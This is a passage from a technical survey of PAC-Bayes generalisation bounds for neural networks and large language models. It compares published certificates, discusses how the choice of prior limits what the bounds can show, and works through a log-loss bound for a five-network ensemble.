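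*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) examines how such a bound changes with model size when developers divide their computing budget efficiently between parameters and training tokens. The bound depends on three quantities. As models grow, the number of parameters per token stays roughly constant, while the variance of the loss across tokens and the performance lost by storing the weights with fewer bits both fall. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and 4 bits per parameter, the KL term is 0.14 nats per token for a model of any size. ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 has only 0.19 images per weight, so its KL term at 4 bits per weight is 15 nats per image. The language-model bounds work largely because these models have more training tokens than parameters.

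The methods certify different things, and none of them has been a test of an ordinary deep ensemble's log loss.

| Work | Loss | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Error rate | Network that redraws its weights for each prediction |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Error rate and capped log loss | The same; by Jensen's inequality, the log loss bound also covers the average over ρ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Error rate | Compressed network with random noise |
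| Lotfi and colleagues | Error rate | One compressed network |
| *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* | Next-token loss, including top-1 error, on new documents | One compressed model |
| *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* | Next-token loss in the training contexts | One compressed model |
| *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* | Next-token loss, token by token | One model with weights stored in few bits |

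### What the prior must already know

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the best bound any posterior can achieve depends on the prior only through the distribution of empirical loss that it produces. For the linear bound with a loss between 0 and 1, inserting the Gibbs posterior gives

−(1/λ) ln E_π[ exp(−λL̂(θ)) ] + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8n).

This formula depends on the data only through the empirical losses of members drawn from the prior. The number of weights, the architecture and the type of data matter only if they change the distribution of these losses. The theorem covers most PAC-Bayes bounds, including the kl form, but not some that use other statistics, such as the variance of the losses.

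Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a prior on half of CIFAR-10 and found that the KL term per example fell from 0.0089 with 9 layers to 0.0042 with 13, although the deeper network has more weights. The deeper network at the centre of the prior made fewer errors on the remaining data, so there was less to gain by moving the posterior away from it, which helps to explain the smaller KL term.

The theorem also means that a prior with no knowledge of the problem cannot give a good bound. Suppose a prior produces the same distribution of training errors for real labels as for random ones. With ten classes and random labels, the bound must be at least 90%, except in the cases where it is allowed to fail, so it must be equally high for the real labels.

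Picard-Weibel and colleagues also calculate how much prior weight good predictors need. For the linear bound to guarantee an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples at 96.5% confidence, the prior must put a total weight of at least 5 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error below 1.65%. They compare this with a prior that sorts MNIST images perfectly into 20 equal clusters, two per digit, but labels the clusters at random. A predictor drawn from this prior labels every cluster correctly with probability 10⁻²⁰, far below the required weight.

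These figures reflect the linear bound more than PAC-Bayes in general. With the kl form, a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on predictors without training errors is enough for the same guarantee. The prior with random cluster labels would have a KL term of 46 nats and an error bound of 0.09%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less prior weight. Their qualitative conclusion still holds, but the requirements on the prior are far weaker than their figures imply.

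### Comparing trained priors with held-out bounds

If the prior comes from a trained network, one can skip the PAC-Bayes step and apply a held-out bound to that network, using the examples that the PAC-Bayes bound would have used. Picard-Weibel and colleagues did this for 14 certificates from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' paper and its follow-up, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), which had found consistently tight certificates on six datasets. The percentages for CIFAR-10 are the shares of the training data used for the prior.

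| Dataset and network | PAC-Bayes bound | Held-out bound | Error rate used in the held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Bioresponse | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Har | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Mammography | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, from the follow-up | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
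| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 70% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

The held-out bound was tighter in every case except Electricity. The comparison is slightly idealised because, for the last eight rows, the calculation treats error rates from the separate test set as if they had been measured on the examples in the PAC-Bayes bound. It also assumes 30,000 or 18,000 such examples for CIFAR-10, where Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had 25,000 or 15,000. Correcting the counts raises the held-out bounds by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the conclusion does not change.

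The two bounds also cover different predictors. The held-out bound applies to the network at the centre of the prior, which is not trained on the remaining data, while the PAC-Bayes bound applies to a posterior that is. The PAC-Bayes bound could be tighter if those extra data improved the network a great deal, but in these experiments they mostly did not.

### Whether the bounds explain generalisation

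Dziugaite and Roy offered their bounds as evidence about why training works. If the trained network lies in a large region of networks that are nearly as good, one can describe it with little precision, and the KL term is small. Their bounds show that such regions exist for networks trained on real labels, but not that ordinary training finds these regions because it is biased towards them.

Lotfi and colleagues agree with Picard-Weibel and colleagues that a trained prior explains nothing beyond what a held-out loss would show. They argue that priors chosen without data are more informative, because the bound then has to account for everything the network learned. Their compression bounds change in the expected direction when the problem changes. Shuffling the pixels of the images, which destroys their spatial structure, makes networks less compressible and the bounds worse. Starting from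 a network trained on another dataset improves the bounds, as does building rotational symmetry into a network that classifies rotated digits. Zhou and colleagues prove a converse, that a classifier which overfits heavily on average cannot have a short description on average.

This is reasonable evidence that networks generalise when the data allow them to find short descriptions. It doesn't explain why natural images allow this for these networks, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit the idea of compression rather than PAC-Bayes theory.

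*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that no bound of this kind can fully explain generalisation. It counts several of the non-vacuous bounds as positive signs that theory can explain why networks avoid overfitting, but argues that a theory must also explain why the chosen prior contains a good predictor at all. Suppose an unknown function takes and returns integers from 0 to 18, and we observe that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The rule f(x) = x fits, but so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19, which maps 0 to 9. Each rule belongs to a family of 361 similar formulas, so a uniform prior over its family gives either rule a complexity term of ln 361, or 5.9 nats. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for both priors and gives no reason to prefer one of them.

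Past experience cannot settle the choice of prior either, because learning which priors work is itself a learning problem. The paper's answer is Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that gives every computer program a prior weight that falls with its length. Program length depends on the programming language, so the paper measures it relative to the information a learner already has. It proves that another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that the predictor's code contains additional information about the data. The method cannot be computed exactly, so it serves as a theoretical ideal.

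Lotfi and colleagues' prior also favours short programs, but their programs can use the architecture, the random matrix and the decompression method without adding to their length. For example, a convolutional network's assumption that nearby pixels are related adds no bits. Their bounds therefore measure how much a network had to learn beyond what its designers already knew about images. This is informative, but it is a smaller claim than a full explanation of generalisation. The bounds are still valid certificates, because their validity doesn't depend on explaining why the prior was good.

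### A certificate for five networks

Suppose we have five trained networks and 5,000 labelled examples that were not used to train them. There are ten classes, and we mix each prediction with a uniform guess, which caps the log loss at 6.9 nats. On these examples, the networks' average loss is 0.25 nats and the equally weighted ensemble's loss is 0.20 nats. We want to bound the ensemble's log loss on new data with δ = 0.05.

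If we chose the weights using these examples, the kl bound still applies. The prior gives each network a weight of 1/5, so the KL term is at most ln 5 = 1.61. The right-hand side of the bound is

(1.61 + ln(2√5,000/0.05)) / 5,000 = (1.61 + 7.95)/5,000 = 0.00191.

Dividing the average loss by the cap gives 0.0362. The largest p for which kl(0.0362|p) is at most 0.00191 is 0.0489, and multiplying by the cap gives 0.34 nats. By Jensen's inequality, this also bounds the ensemble's loss. With equal weights the KL term is zero, and the bound is 0.33.

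If we had chosen equal weights beforehand, the ensemble would be a fixed predictor, and the Chernoff bound would apply directly to its own loss. This bound has the same form, with ln(1/δ)/n on the right-hand side. It holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the hardest to estimate among those with the same mean. The right-hand side is 3.00/5,000 = 0.00060, the scaled loss is 0.0290, and the resulting bound is 0.24 nats.

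Roughly half of the difference between 0.34 and 0.24 is the Jensen gap of 0.05, which the first-order bound cannot use. The rest comes from requiring the bound to hold for every choice of weights at once. Some other ways of choosing weights add less to the bound. The table assumes that the chosen ensemble still has a loss of 0.20 on the examples used for the bound.

| Procedure | Bound on the ensemble's log loss |
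|---|---|
| Any weights, chosen on all 5,000 examples, kl bound | 0.34 |
| Best of 1,001 weightings listed beforehand (steps of one tenth), Chernoff bound | 0.28 |
| Weights chosen on 2,500 examples, Chernoff bound on the other 2,500 | 0.26 |
| Equal weights fixed beforehand, Chernoff bound | 0.24 |

The kl bound for learned weights is therefore the worst of these options for someone planning ahead. It is still useful to someone who has already tuned the weights on all 5,000 examples and has no fresh data, because the Chernoff bound is no longer valid for the tuned ensemble. It also covers every later change of weights, such as dropping two networks to save computing time, without new data or a list of options fixed in advance. Hauptvogel and Igel's vote certificates have the same advantage for the error rate.
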